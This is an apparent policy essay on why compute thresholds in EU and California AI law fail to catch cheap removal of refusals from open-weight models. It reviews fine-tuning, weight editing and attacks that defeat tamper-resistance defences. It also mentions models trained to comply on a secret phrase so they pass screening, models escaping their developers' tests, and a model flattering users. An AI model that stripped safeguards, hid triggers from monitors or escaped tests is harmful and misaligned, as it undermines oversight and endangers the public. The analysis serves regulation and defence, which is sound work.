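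A regulator could also look at the content of the fine-tuning data. Williams and colleagues consider a rule for models fine-tuned on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The rule would target a plausible source of danger, but they doubt that anyone could always separate biological-weapons data from general biology.

The content of the training data is an even less reliable guide to safety removal, since Hsiung and colleagues weakened refusals just as much with specially selected harmless examples as with harmful ones. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, in a way that evaded inspection of the training data. OpenAI could at least see those examples, whereas nobody inspects the data when a model is fine-tuned on a private computer.

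Williams and colleagues would mainly ask whether someone knowingly altered a regulated model's safeguards, rather than how much compute or data they used. High compute use would be one of several signs of other risky changes. They suggest that the compute cutoff could start at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original developer. If that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff would be 10^24 FLOP, more than a million times what Volkov used.

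### Removing refusals without training

People can also remove refusals without training, by editing a model's weights directly, as Volkov did in one of his tests. Such an edit uses no training compute or training examples, so a threshold on either would not catch it, however low it was set.

Weight editing is now the most common way to produce new models without safeguards. In early 2026, 10a Labs found that a single weight-editing program accounted for 54% of the altered models that appeared after October 2025, when new software made the work much easier. The true share of weight editing is probably higher, because the descriptions of many other models did not name a method or a program. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024.

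Counting the original model's compute toward the threshold could avoid this problem if the law applied to anyone who altered a model, instead of anyone who trained one. Any change to the weights would then add the original compute to the modifier's total. The modifier's own compute would make no difference to whether the law applied, so the threshold would only determine which original models were covered.

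### Copies and adapters

A person who downloads an adapter like Volkov's and applies it to their own copy of the model does no training, and so stays below any threshold based on their own compute.

The adapter would also complicate a rule that added the original model's training compute. The file contains none of the original model, so a court would have to decide whether the adapter's publisher had released a modified model or only a component. If the law counted only complete models, the publisher could avoid it by releasing the adapter alone. If it counted adapters, it would also cover the many harmless ones that people share to give a model a particular style or skill.

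Most altered models spread as complete copies. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed versions of the models in its collection, an average of 2.4 per model. The people who made these versions converted the models into formats that run on ordinary computers, without removing any safeguards themselves. Only 24% of those who produced altered models also distributed compressed copies. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models.

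A rule that counted conversion as modification would make those distributors responsible for the safety of every model they convert, including tens of thousands with their safeguards intact. If conversion didn't count, the rule would reach only the original producer, who might already have deleted the model. One account that published 936 compressed copies no longer has a profile on Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, copies made from those files remain available elsewhere.

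### Keeping a run below the line

Williams and colleagues warn that people can stop fine-tuning just below a compute threshold or design their training to use less compute. Large developers who use less compute usually get a weaker model, but someone removing refusals can use far less and lose little. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of LoRA fine-tuning levelled off beyond about 65 examples, so a person with thousands of examples could discard most of them.

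Measuring compute would also become a problem at this scale. The two ways of estimating the compute of Volkov's larger run differ by a factor of two, which doesn't matter when the threshold is a million times higher. With a threshold of 5×10^17, the choice of method would determine whether the person had broken the law, and few people keep detailed enough records of a 45-minute job to settle the question.

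### Computers that no cloud company sees

Cloud companies can help regulators enforce very high thresholds because few organisations own enough chips for training runs that large. They can help less with small runs, because many gaming computers can handle LoRA training on an 8-billion-parameter model. Alderete and colleagues ran almost nine hours of their early experiments on a laptop.

The same is true of much of the hardware people buy to run models at home. A graphics card that can run a model can often fine-tune it or edit its weights too, and the shop that sells the card cannot know which the buyer intends. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that open-weight models can run without the internet, so their developers cannot see what people do with them either.

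Some people will rent a chip anyway, but a rental record shows only who paid, for which chip and for how long. A cloud company could not tell from this whether a customer had spent the time removing refusals or training a classifier to detect harmful prompts. A law requiring it to report everyone who used more than 10^17 FLOP would cover anyone who ran a single A100 at full speed for more than about five minutes.

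## Do some harmful modifications cost much more?

Some harmful modifications take much more compute, but few come near a regulatory threshold. Researchers used about 1.3×10^19 FLOP when they tried to teach a model the biology that had been deliberately left out of its training data. That is more than a hundred times the most that Volkov could have used to remove the refusals from a model of similar size, but about 2,600 times below the lowest threshold in any of the compute rules. Only an attempt to give a model new dangerous abilities with a large budget, like the one OpenAI assumed in a 2025 study, would plausibly cross a threshold.

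The cost depends on the goal of the modification. Someone who only wants a model to stop refusing can leave its knowledge as it is. Others may want to recover knowledge that the developer kept out of the model or tried to erase, or to add a dangerous ability that the model never had.

### Refusals designed to survive fine-tuning

Several research groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive. SEAM trains the model so that fine-tuning it on harmful material also damages its general abilities.

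*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the largest fine-tuning runs in earlier tests of such safeguards. TAR's developers used at most 500 steps with up to 128 examples each, or 64,000 examples in all. If each example had 300 tokens, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on them would take about 9×10^17 FLOP. Complete success in those tests would therefore have shown only that TAR could withstand about as much compute as Volkov used on Llama 3 70B.

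TAR did not do as well when other groups tested it. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that the best last several hundred, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues.

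Part of the explanation is that outside testers search harder for settings that work. By trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues defeated all five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B in their study, including one hardened with TAR. If each attempt had used as much compute as the largest test by TAR's developers, the 40 attempts would total about 4×10^19 FLOP, or 1/900 of the lowest threshold.

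Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past the defenses TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning, so there was no training compute for a regulator to count. The share of harmful requests answered rose from under 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%, though TAR held up better than SEAM.

### Knowledge kept out of the training data

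A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could be safer if it never acquired that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed every document that contained at least two of about 6,000 terms related to biological threats, which was 8% to 9% of the documents.

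They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. On the questions that were hardest to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the most strictly filtered one 35%, while random guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model was fairly weak because the team stopped training once it passed 50% on the full set of questions. Filtering had almost no effect on general ability.

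To see how easily someone could reverse this, the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose knowledge the team had suppressed after training. By the formula for full fine-tuning, the longest runs took 6 × 6.86 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3×10^19 FLOP. With LoRA, they took about 8×10^18 FLOP.

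The running time gives a similar figure. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take this to be the total for all four runs and so estimate that one run costs about $50. The FLOP count supports their reading, because four runs in 17 hours would mean the chips reached about 35% of their peak speed, which is normal, while one run would mean 10% or less.

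The one-third rule is far from covering this kind of modification. To cross it with full fine-tuning, a modifier would need a third of the original 550 billion tokens, or 600 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used. The models are also too small for the rule to apply in the ordinary way. Training each one took about 3.1×10^22 FLOP, which is less than the 10^23 at which the European Commission treats a language model as general-purpose, and less than the EU's lowest fallback figure for modifications, 3.3×10^22.

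A larger model would need more compute for the same text. Full fine-tuning of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 305 million tokens would take about 7×10^20 FLOP, but a third of that model's original training compute is about 17,000 times that amount.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be good training data rather than compute. They note that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They used biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions and documents that are fairly harmless, yet the team that built them reported spending over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a dangerous collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, though they add that nobody has measured how data quality affects the result. On these figures, the data would cost hundreds of times more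 than the $50 of chip time. Whoever paid for it could share the retrained model or an adapter, so others would not have to pay again.

### What filtering cannot do

Filtering leaves a model able to use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. An extra safeguard applied after training reduced this ability, but none of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. This weakness may be modest, since a person who has found the right document could read it without the model.

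Filtering training data also does little to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than an unfiltered version, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They argue that a model can pick up a tendency to comply from almost any text, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove.

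Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach the same view from a wider survey in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Filtering a whole field of science out of the training data seems to work fairly durably, while filtering for tendencies or narrow scientific topics does not. They also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make the work onerous.

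### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Maiwald and colleagues measured how the compute needed to restore a removed ability changes with model size, using models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins until they matched unfiltered ones. Recovering the ability to predict viral sequences took 0.3–0.4×10^18 FLOP at 150 million parameters. At 3 billion, it took 14–24×10^18 FLOP, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100, costing $47 to $79.

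A twentyfold increase in model size therefore raised the compute by a factor of about 30 to 80. The text needed rose from 0.1–0.16% of the original training data to 0.25–0.4%, with most of that rise coming before 650 million parameters. The one-third rule would require 33%. The rule would probably not cover these models, because the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model concerns text, speech, images and video.

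Modifying another specialised biological model may take even less compute. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a filtered model's internal activity already contained some of the ability its developers had tried to exclude, without any fine-tuning.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by suppressing a subject during pre-training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and every 50 training steps they inserted one that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text the model had to train on to match one trained on unfiltered text.

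| Parameters | Tokens to recover, filtering alone | Tokens to recover, with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The amounts of compute are small even where the ratios are large. Full fine-tuning of the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3×10^16 FLOP, which is 2.6 million times below the lowest threshold. The number of tokens grew a little more slowly than the number of parameters. If that continued up to 70 billion parameters, recovery would take about 50 million tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP. This is a long extrapolation from four small models, and the largest had a slightly weaker suppression setting. Still, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than a thousand for recovery to reach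 any threshold.

These counts are not comparable with the 305 million tokens in the biology experiment. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, an ability that returns quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could answer questions. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models had also lost their advantage over models trained on more precisely filtered data by the end of a longer fine-tuning run.

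Erasing knowledge after training works less well than either approach. When Glarou and Jaggi applied a standard erasure method to their largest filtered model, recovering the knowledge took only about 50% more text than with filtering alone. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of relevant samples fully restored knowledge that researchers had tried to erase.

### Models that give wrong answers once stripped

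Russinovich's defence, Fool's Gold, trains a model to give false answers once someone removes its refusals. It worked far better on some models than on others. An AI judge found a fatal error in 86% of the answers that Google's Gemma 4 gave to hazardous requests, compared with 2% for a model stripped of its refusals without the defence. The figures were 73% and 45% for OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, and 20% and 14% for the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, which Russinovich counts as a failure. A human expert marked a sample of the answers differently from the AI judge, and correcting for this roughly halved the estimated improvement.

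A user can sometimes get around the errors by comparing many answers. Combining 64 answers to each request produced a fully correct procedure for 8% of test requests on one model and 63% on another. The extra computing power is used to run the model, which no existing threshold counts.

The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on what the training examples contained. Long training on harmless, correct examples halved the rate of fatal errors in a 14-billion-parameter model, but mainly by making its answers vaguer. The share of critical details it got right stayed at 16%, compared with about 52% for a stripped model that never had the defence. A hundred examples containing relevant outside information raised the share to 38%, while a similar set with deliberately false information brought no improvement.

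If those hundred examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass of LoRA training over them would take about 6×10^15 FLOP. The user's difficulty is finding correct information, which more compute does not provide. Russinovich therefore excludes users who already have correct information from the threat model for his defence.

The defence also has drawbacks. It works only for a new model, since anyone can use an unprotected copy that is already public. People who download a stripped copy without knowing about the defence may trust its false answers, and some wrong answers could be more dangerous than right ones. In an audit of stripped models' answers, 6.9% of those from defended models were potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich had not released any defended model.

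### Adding an ability the model never had

The best public evidence on adding dangerous abilities comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It describes how OpenAI trained private versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the model in August 2025. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reduce refusal rates to nearly zero, with little loss of ability. It then trained one version on biology, with expert data and a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

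The biology version improved on many tests, with much of the gain coming from its willingness to answer and its use of the browser. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's internal tests. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The hacking version hardly improved. It solved none of the exercises in simulated computer networks without hints, and its usual mistakes were general ones, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

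According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it had strong reasons to try hard, since outsiders could attempt the same thing after release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that better tools might have produced more capability. Their result is for a 2025 model, and they warn that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level.

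They do not report how much compute they used. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a large budget, such as a seven-figure dollar sum for GPU time. At $2.95 an hour for an H100 running at half its peak speed, $1 million buys about 6×10^23 FLOP and $10 million about 6×10^24.

A project of that size could cross the EU's thresholds for modified models. Even $1 million would buy 18 times the compute of the lowest fallback figure, and $10 million would buy more than a third of the compute used to train any model below about 1.8×10^25 FLOP. However, $10 million would buy only about a seventeenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws. A real attacker might spend much less than the assumed budget, especially if more training helped little, as in the hacking tests.

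### The modifications on one scale

The table compares each modification with the lowest threshold, the EU's 3.3×10^22 FLOP. The figures for TAR and Fool's Gold depend on the assumed length of the examples.

| Modification | Model size (parameters) | FLOP | Compared with 3.3×10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning (Kuo and colleagues) | up to 8 billion | no training | – |
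| Partly repairing a Fool's Gold model (Russinovich) | 14 billion | about 6×10^15 per pass | 6 million times below |
| Recovering suppressed medical knowledge (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 1.3×10^16 | 2.6 million times below |
| Removing refusals (Volkov) | 70 billion | at most 8.4×10^17 | 40,000 times below |
| Largest fine-tuning test by TAR's developers | 8 billion | about 9×10^17 | 36,000 times below |
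| Relearning filtered biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 1.3×10^19 | 2,600 times below |
| Recovering viral-protein ability (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | 1.4–2.4×10^19 | 1,400 to 2,400 times below |
| OpenAI's assumed attacker, with $1 million to $10 million | about 120 billion | 6×10^23 to 6×10^24 | 18 to 180 times above |

Filtering is the only defence that clearly raises the compute an attacker needs, and it would have to raise it another thousandfold to matter for a threshold. Filtering helps mainly by making an attacker gather specialised data, and Fool's Gold similarly makes an attacker check answers against a reliable source. Both probably deter someone with no training in biology more than they deter an expert. A compute threshold measures neither difficulty, so a developer who wanted to show a regulator that such a defence worked would have to report the data,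 time and expertise needed to defeat it.

### The gap between a model and its stripped version

The compute used for a modification is also a poor predictor of the resulting harm. Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI used the same 51 training examples to strip the safeguards from models of different sizes. The difference in dangerous ability between the safeguarded and stripped versions, which they call the "safety gap", grew with model size.

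If the 51 examples averaged 300 tokens, one pass of LoRA training took about 5×10^14 FLOP on an 8-billion-parameter model and 4×10^15 on a 70-billion-parameter one. A gaming card running at its rated speed could do the extra computation for the larger model in less than a minute. By contrast, Meta used about 5.6×10^24 FLOP more to pre-train Llama 3 70B than the 8-billion-parameter version, and that additional pre-training gave the larger model more knowledge for fine-tuning to expose.

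For the same reason, the modification that takes the least compute can be the most dangerous. OpenAI's specially trained version of gpt-oss-120b was still no better than o3 overall. Removing the refusals from a stronger open-weight model would expose greater abilities with far less training. By August 2026, Russinovich had described two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, as approaching the strongest proprietary systems.

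Filtering pre-training data can narrow the gap by leaving larger models with less harmful capability for fine-tuning to expose. When Maiwald and colleagues scaled their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. OpenAI took a milder measure with gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of some biological data in its pre-training, and the model still did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model that had all the data.

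## What could catch safety removal, and what can compute thresholds still do?

A compute threshold can identify the company that trained a model, but not the person who strips its refusals. The law can make that company test a stripped copy before publishing the weights. The most practical rules that ignore compute apply to things other people can see, such as an altered model on a public website. If someone alters a copy and keeps it at home, no rule is likely to catch them until they do something harmful with it.

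### The threshold as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that nobody meant them to catch small modifications. In Heim and Koessler's account, regulators use a threshold to identify models that might cause large-scale harm and to make their developers put enough resources into understanding the risks. Tests of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs. A developer that took precautions only because its model crossed the threshold should be able to drop them if the tests show little danger.

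Heim and Koessler accept that a model's abilities, or a direct estimate of its risk, would be a better guide than compute. But a regulator needs a figure while the developer is still planning the model, before there is a model to test. The number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until after release.

The filter can also miss capable models. According to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. They still leave this stage out of the count, partly because the known relation between compute and performance describes only pre-training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning done before release. Counting fine-tuning would not help catch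 safety removal, because removing safety training adds almost nothing to the total.

Heim and Koessler also accept that some models trained with little compute are dangerous, and they leave those partly to other rules. They write that most requirements in a complete system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. A threshold can therefore miss safety removal and still serve its purpose, but their defence of it assumes that other rules cover what it misses.

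### Making the original developer test a stripped copy

Safety removal is also cheap for developers to try. A company about to publish a 70-billion-parameter model can remove the refusals from a copy for a few dollars and test what it will do. OpenAI went much further with gpt-oss before releasing it, and Dombrowski's team has published software for doing this. Toh and Jain explain that testing only the ordinary version is not enough, because the public will go on to use many altered versions that nobody has tested.

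EU law comes close to requiring such a test. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that companies can sign to help show compliance, is more specific. Signatories agree to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model, and to test with as much skill as a realistic misuser would bring. For an open-weight model, realistic misusers include anyone who can rent a chip, so a signatory that tested only the version that refuses would struggle to claim it had followed the Code. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out, so it must show compliance with the Act in another way.

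California's SB 53 requires less. An analysis for a state Assembly committee called it "a very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Large developers write their own plans for managing catastrophic risk, and according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the law penalises them for failing to follow those plans but not for missing a minimum shared by all companies. A developer would therefore have to test a copy stripped of its refusals only if its plan promised that test. The law also requires risk summaries, normally every three months, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), these cover a developer's internal use of its own models.

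Any such duty would have to specify how hard the tester should try. Volkov's run cost less than $2.50, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. A reasonable rule would require the cheap attack for every covered model and the expensive one only for models whose abilities already worry the testers. It also matters who does the testing, because a developer that wants to publish a model has a reason to find little danger. Outsiders broke the TAR defence far more easily than its developers had.

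In September 2026 California created a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models. The federal FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Assessors could also test a copy of a model with its refusals fine-tuned away, and the fine-tuning would add almost nothing to the cost.

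A test achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. A developer whose model proves too dangerous without its refusals can retrain it on filtered data, give access to a few trusted users first, or keep the weights private. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer correct the mistake. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company reversed an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A serious duty on original developers therefore has to govern which models' weights may become public.

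### Developers outside the filter

A testing duty doesn't cover models below the threshold, such as Llama 3 8B in the EU. This gap matters more for fraud and harassment than for weapons, because fraud and harassment need little specialist knowledge.

The American threshold leaves a larger gap, because several leading developers' models appear to fall below 10^26. Before passing SB 53, California's legislators removed its coverage of foundation models below the compute threshold, along with a power for the state's attorney general to adjust the definition of a covered developer. A definition can also be too broad and burden models that pose little risk, as Maldonado writes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

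National borders create another gap in enforcement. The AI Act covers any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model. But a company with no staff or assets in Europe might ignore the request, and Europeans could still download the weights from a site elsewhere. A release from one country with weak rules can therefore make a model available worldwide.

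An international treaty could close that gap for developers but not for people who modify existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute limits. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and regulate chip clusters of about 16 H100s or more. Volkov's 45-minute run on a single chip was far below both limits.

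### Rules that do not count compute

A law could instead depend on how a model behaves, what someone did to it, or what they did with it. The table compares the main options. A red-teamer attacks a system to find its faults.

| What the rule applies to | Who could detect a breach | Who might be wrongly covered | Effect once copies have spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large change in a model's behaviour | anyone with a copy to test | companies that weaken refusals by accident; developers correcting excessive refusals | reaches public copies only |
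| The EU's "significant change" to systemic risk | the European Commission | companies making commercial models less cautious | needs a separate case against each supplier |
| Knowingly removing safeguards | almost nobody, if done in private | red-teamers and researchers | none for people who only download |
| Distributing models without safeguards | hosting sites, researchers, police | researchers sharing models for study; writers of violent fiction | reaches each new upload |
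| Hosting sites that fail to act | regulators | small sites without staff to test models | limited to sites that the law can reach |
| Harmful use | victims, police, online platforms | few people | still works |

### Testing for changed behaviour

Safety removal takes very little compute but is obvious in behaviour, because the altered model answers requests that the original refused. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, proposed a framework for deciding whether a modified model counts as a new one based on how much its behaviour has changed. A regulator could apply the same idea to refusals by comparing how the original and altered models respond to identical requests.

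The comparison with the original model is essential because some unaltered models refuse far less often than others. With a single pass mark for every model, a regulator might blame some modifiers for low refusal rates that the original models already had. Base models would also fail, since they were never trained to refuse.

The computing cost would be small. Suppose a hosting site put 100 harmful questions to every new fine-tuned model and allowed five minutes on one H100 for each model, including loading it. Screening 100,000 models, roughly the number added to Hugging Face each year, would take about 8,300 GPU-hours and cost around $25,000 at November 2026 prices. That excludes the cost of running the AI model that judges the answers, screening the largest models, and paying staff to review doubtful cases, but a large company could still easily afford it.

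False alarms would be the greater problem, because so few fine-tuned models have had their safeguards removed. If 1% or 2% have, then 100,000 new models include 1,000 to 2,000 of them. A test that caught all of these but also flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 4,900 false alarms, or 70% to 85% of all its alarms. The 5% is an assumption, and the real rate might be higher because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Such a test could justify a warning label or a question to the uploader, but it would be poor grounds for a fine.

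A publisher could also cheat by training the model to refuse only the test questions, or to comply only when the user includes a secret phrase. Keeping the questions private would prevent the first trick but not the second.

The EU's "significant change" test could serve as the legal basis for a behavioural rule, but the duties that follow would be poorly suited to safety removal. A hobbyist whose upload somehow counted as commercial would have to protect the model from theft, even though anyone could already download it for free. They would also have to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the simplest way to reduce them would be to restore the refusals they had removed.

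### Making removal or distribution an offence

A rule against knowingly removing safeguards, the kind of test that Williams and colleagues prefer to a compute figure, would distinguish Volkov's fine-tuning from training a safety classifier with a similar amount of compute. Violations would be hard to prove because outsiders can't see a fine-tuning run on a private computer. Publishers currently make the resulting models easy to find by advertising them. After a ban, they would probably stop mentioning the removal in their descriptions, and investigators would have to rely on testing.

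An outright ban on removing refusals would also forbid useful work. OpenAI stripped gpt-oss to decide whether to release it, and a law that required developers to test stripped copies could not also ban making them. An exemption for universities, like the one in New York's RAISE Act, would not have been enough, because Volkov began his work as a project for a course on AI alignment and Dombrowski's team works at an AI safety organisation. A ban on distributing stripped models, with an exemption for sharing them under controlled conditions, would still allow developers' tests and outside research.

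Criminal law already has a narrower example. Williams and colleagues describe an offence in the UK's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 that covers AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence depends on the model's purpose, which is never legitimate, so lawmakers did not need to decide how much modification is too much. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such material, according to Casper and colleagues. Refusals in a language model, by contrast, protect against many different harms and sometimes block harmless requests. An offence that depended on missing refusals would cover a security firm that needs a model to explain how malware works and a novelist who wants one to write a murder scene, unless prosecutors also had to prove a harmful purpose.

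### Duties on hosting sites

Hosting sites are the most promising place to enforce a rule, because a few of them distribute most altered models. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give people a way to report illegal content. That requirement does not help with most stripped models, because EU law does not make a model illegal for failing to refuse. Legislators could require sites to test new uploads, label those without refusals, ask for identification before a download, or remove the most dangerous ones.

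Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to identify widely used models. Hosting sites might use a similar combination for copies with their refusals removed, closely examining only those that have passed a certain number of downloads and whose original model crossed a compute threshold. This would focus scrutiny on the models with the most dangerous knowledge, regardless of how much compute the modifier used.

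Removing a model from a hosting site deters only casual users, and the site would struggle to keep the same model from being uploaded again. It can recognise an identical file by its digital fingerprint, but compressing the model changes the fingerprint. Casper and colleagues list tracing a model's origins among the unsolved technical problems. People can also share an adapter in a chat group without using a hosting site, and models removed from large sites would move to smaller sites or sites abroad.

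### Punishing harmful use

Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whichever model the offender uses, so laws against them still apply after a model's weights have spread. Investigators do not need to show where the model came from or how its refusals were removed. These laws also do not restrict red-teamers and novelists who use models without refusals.

These laws work mainly after harm has occurred, which is tolerable for a scam but much less so for a biological weapon. Courts could add some deterrence by making modifiers pay for damage. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments clarify how civil liability law applies to people who modify models, or issue voluntary guidance, before introducing new regulation. They think this may be insufficient and expect duties on original developers to be necessary. Direct duties on modifiers may also become justified where modifiers can still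 raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They warn that developers under pressure to prevent misuse might restrict modifications too much, which would hurt people who adapt models for good purposes.

### The case for publishing weights

The strong versions of these rules all limit what developers may publish, and publication has large benefits. Toh and Jain, who favour limits, list private use, independent scrutiny, research that others can repeat, and less dependence on a handful of companies. Publication also helps safety research. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders study a model close to the best available. Nearly all the experiments on removing refusals also used open-weight models, so the public knows how fragile safety training is largely because companies published their weights.

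In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to Toh and Jain. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act as models improved. Safety removal already took little compute by then, so the finding depended on the lack of good evidence that a model stripped of its refusals could enable much more harm than other sources of help.

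Models have since improved, and Casper and colleagues argue that open-weight models may soon have capabilities that closed-model developers already treat as dangerous. Versions with their refusals removed have also become much more common.

Evidence of serious harm is more mixed. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, mentions several apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons using AI products, but does not specify whether the products were open-weight models. The incidents behind California's latest proposals mostly involve models escaping from their own developers' tests, which does not depend on public weights. Outside child abuse imagery, the best evidence on altered open-weight models is still the fraud and malware tools that 10a Labs found, which are less harmful than the catastrophes the thresholds are meant to address.

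Toh and Jain conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models. They would give vetted organisations access to these models through services that record use, keep small teaching models fully open, and require registration and identity checks for models in between. One criterion for deciding which conditions apply would be whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning by an attacker. No current open-weight model of ordinary design would do well on this criterion, so how strictly a model is controlled would depend on how they judge its abilities.

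The evidence supports compulsory tests of model copies with their refusals removed more than it supports a general ban on publishing large models. A test would supply the information that the 2024 review lacked, and a model with little dangerous knowledge would pass it. A ban based on compute alone would treat that model like any other of the same size.

### California's November 2026 proposals

California's Government Operations Agency published a plan for stronger AI laws on 18 November 2026, with advice from four outside experts. The plan follows an order Governor Newsom issued in September. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also order the immediate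 shutdown of a model in an emergency. None of this is law yet, but legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own standard, and a common minimum would fix that weakness. The state could include in that minimum a test of model copies with their refusals removed. If the standards applied literally to every AI company, they would also cover developers below 10^26 FLOP, including those that publish smaller open-weight models. They would still not cover a person who removes a model's refusals at home, because that person is not an AI company.

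A report by state advisers, which Newsom commissioned and which was published in June 2025, had already opposed classifying developers purely by training compute, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. The November plan appears to widen the law's scope by also considering research spending. In a statement included in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the idea that heavy spending on AI research should make a company a large frontier developer regardless of its revenue. That would bring in well-funded laboratories with few sales. But under SB 53 a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, so a company that trains below 10^26 operations would stay outside the heavier duties unless legislators also changed the compute test.

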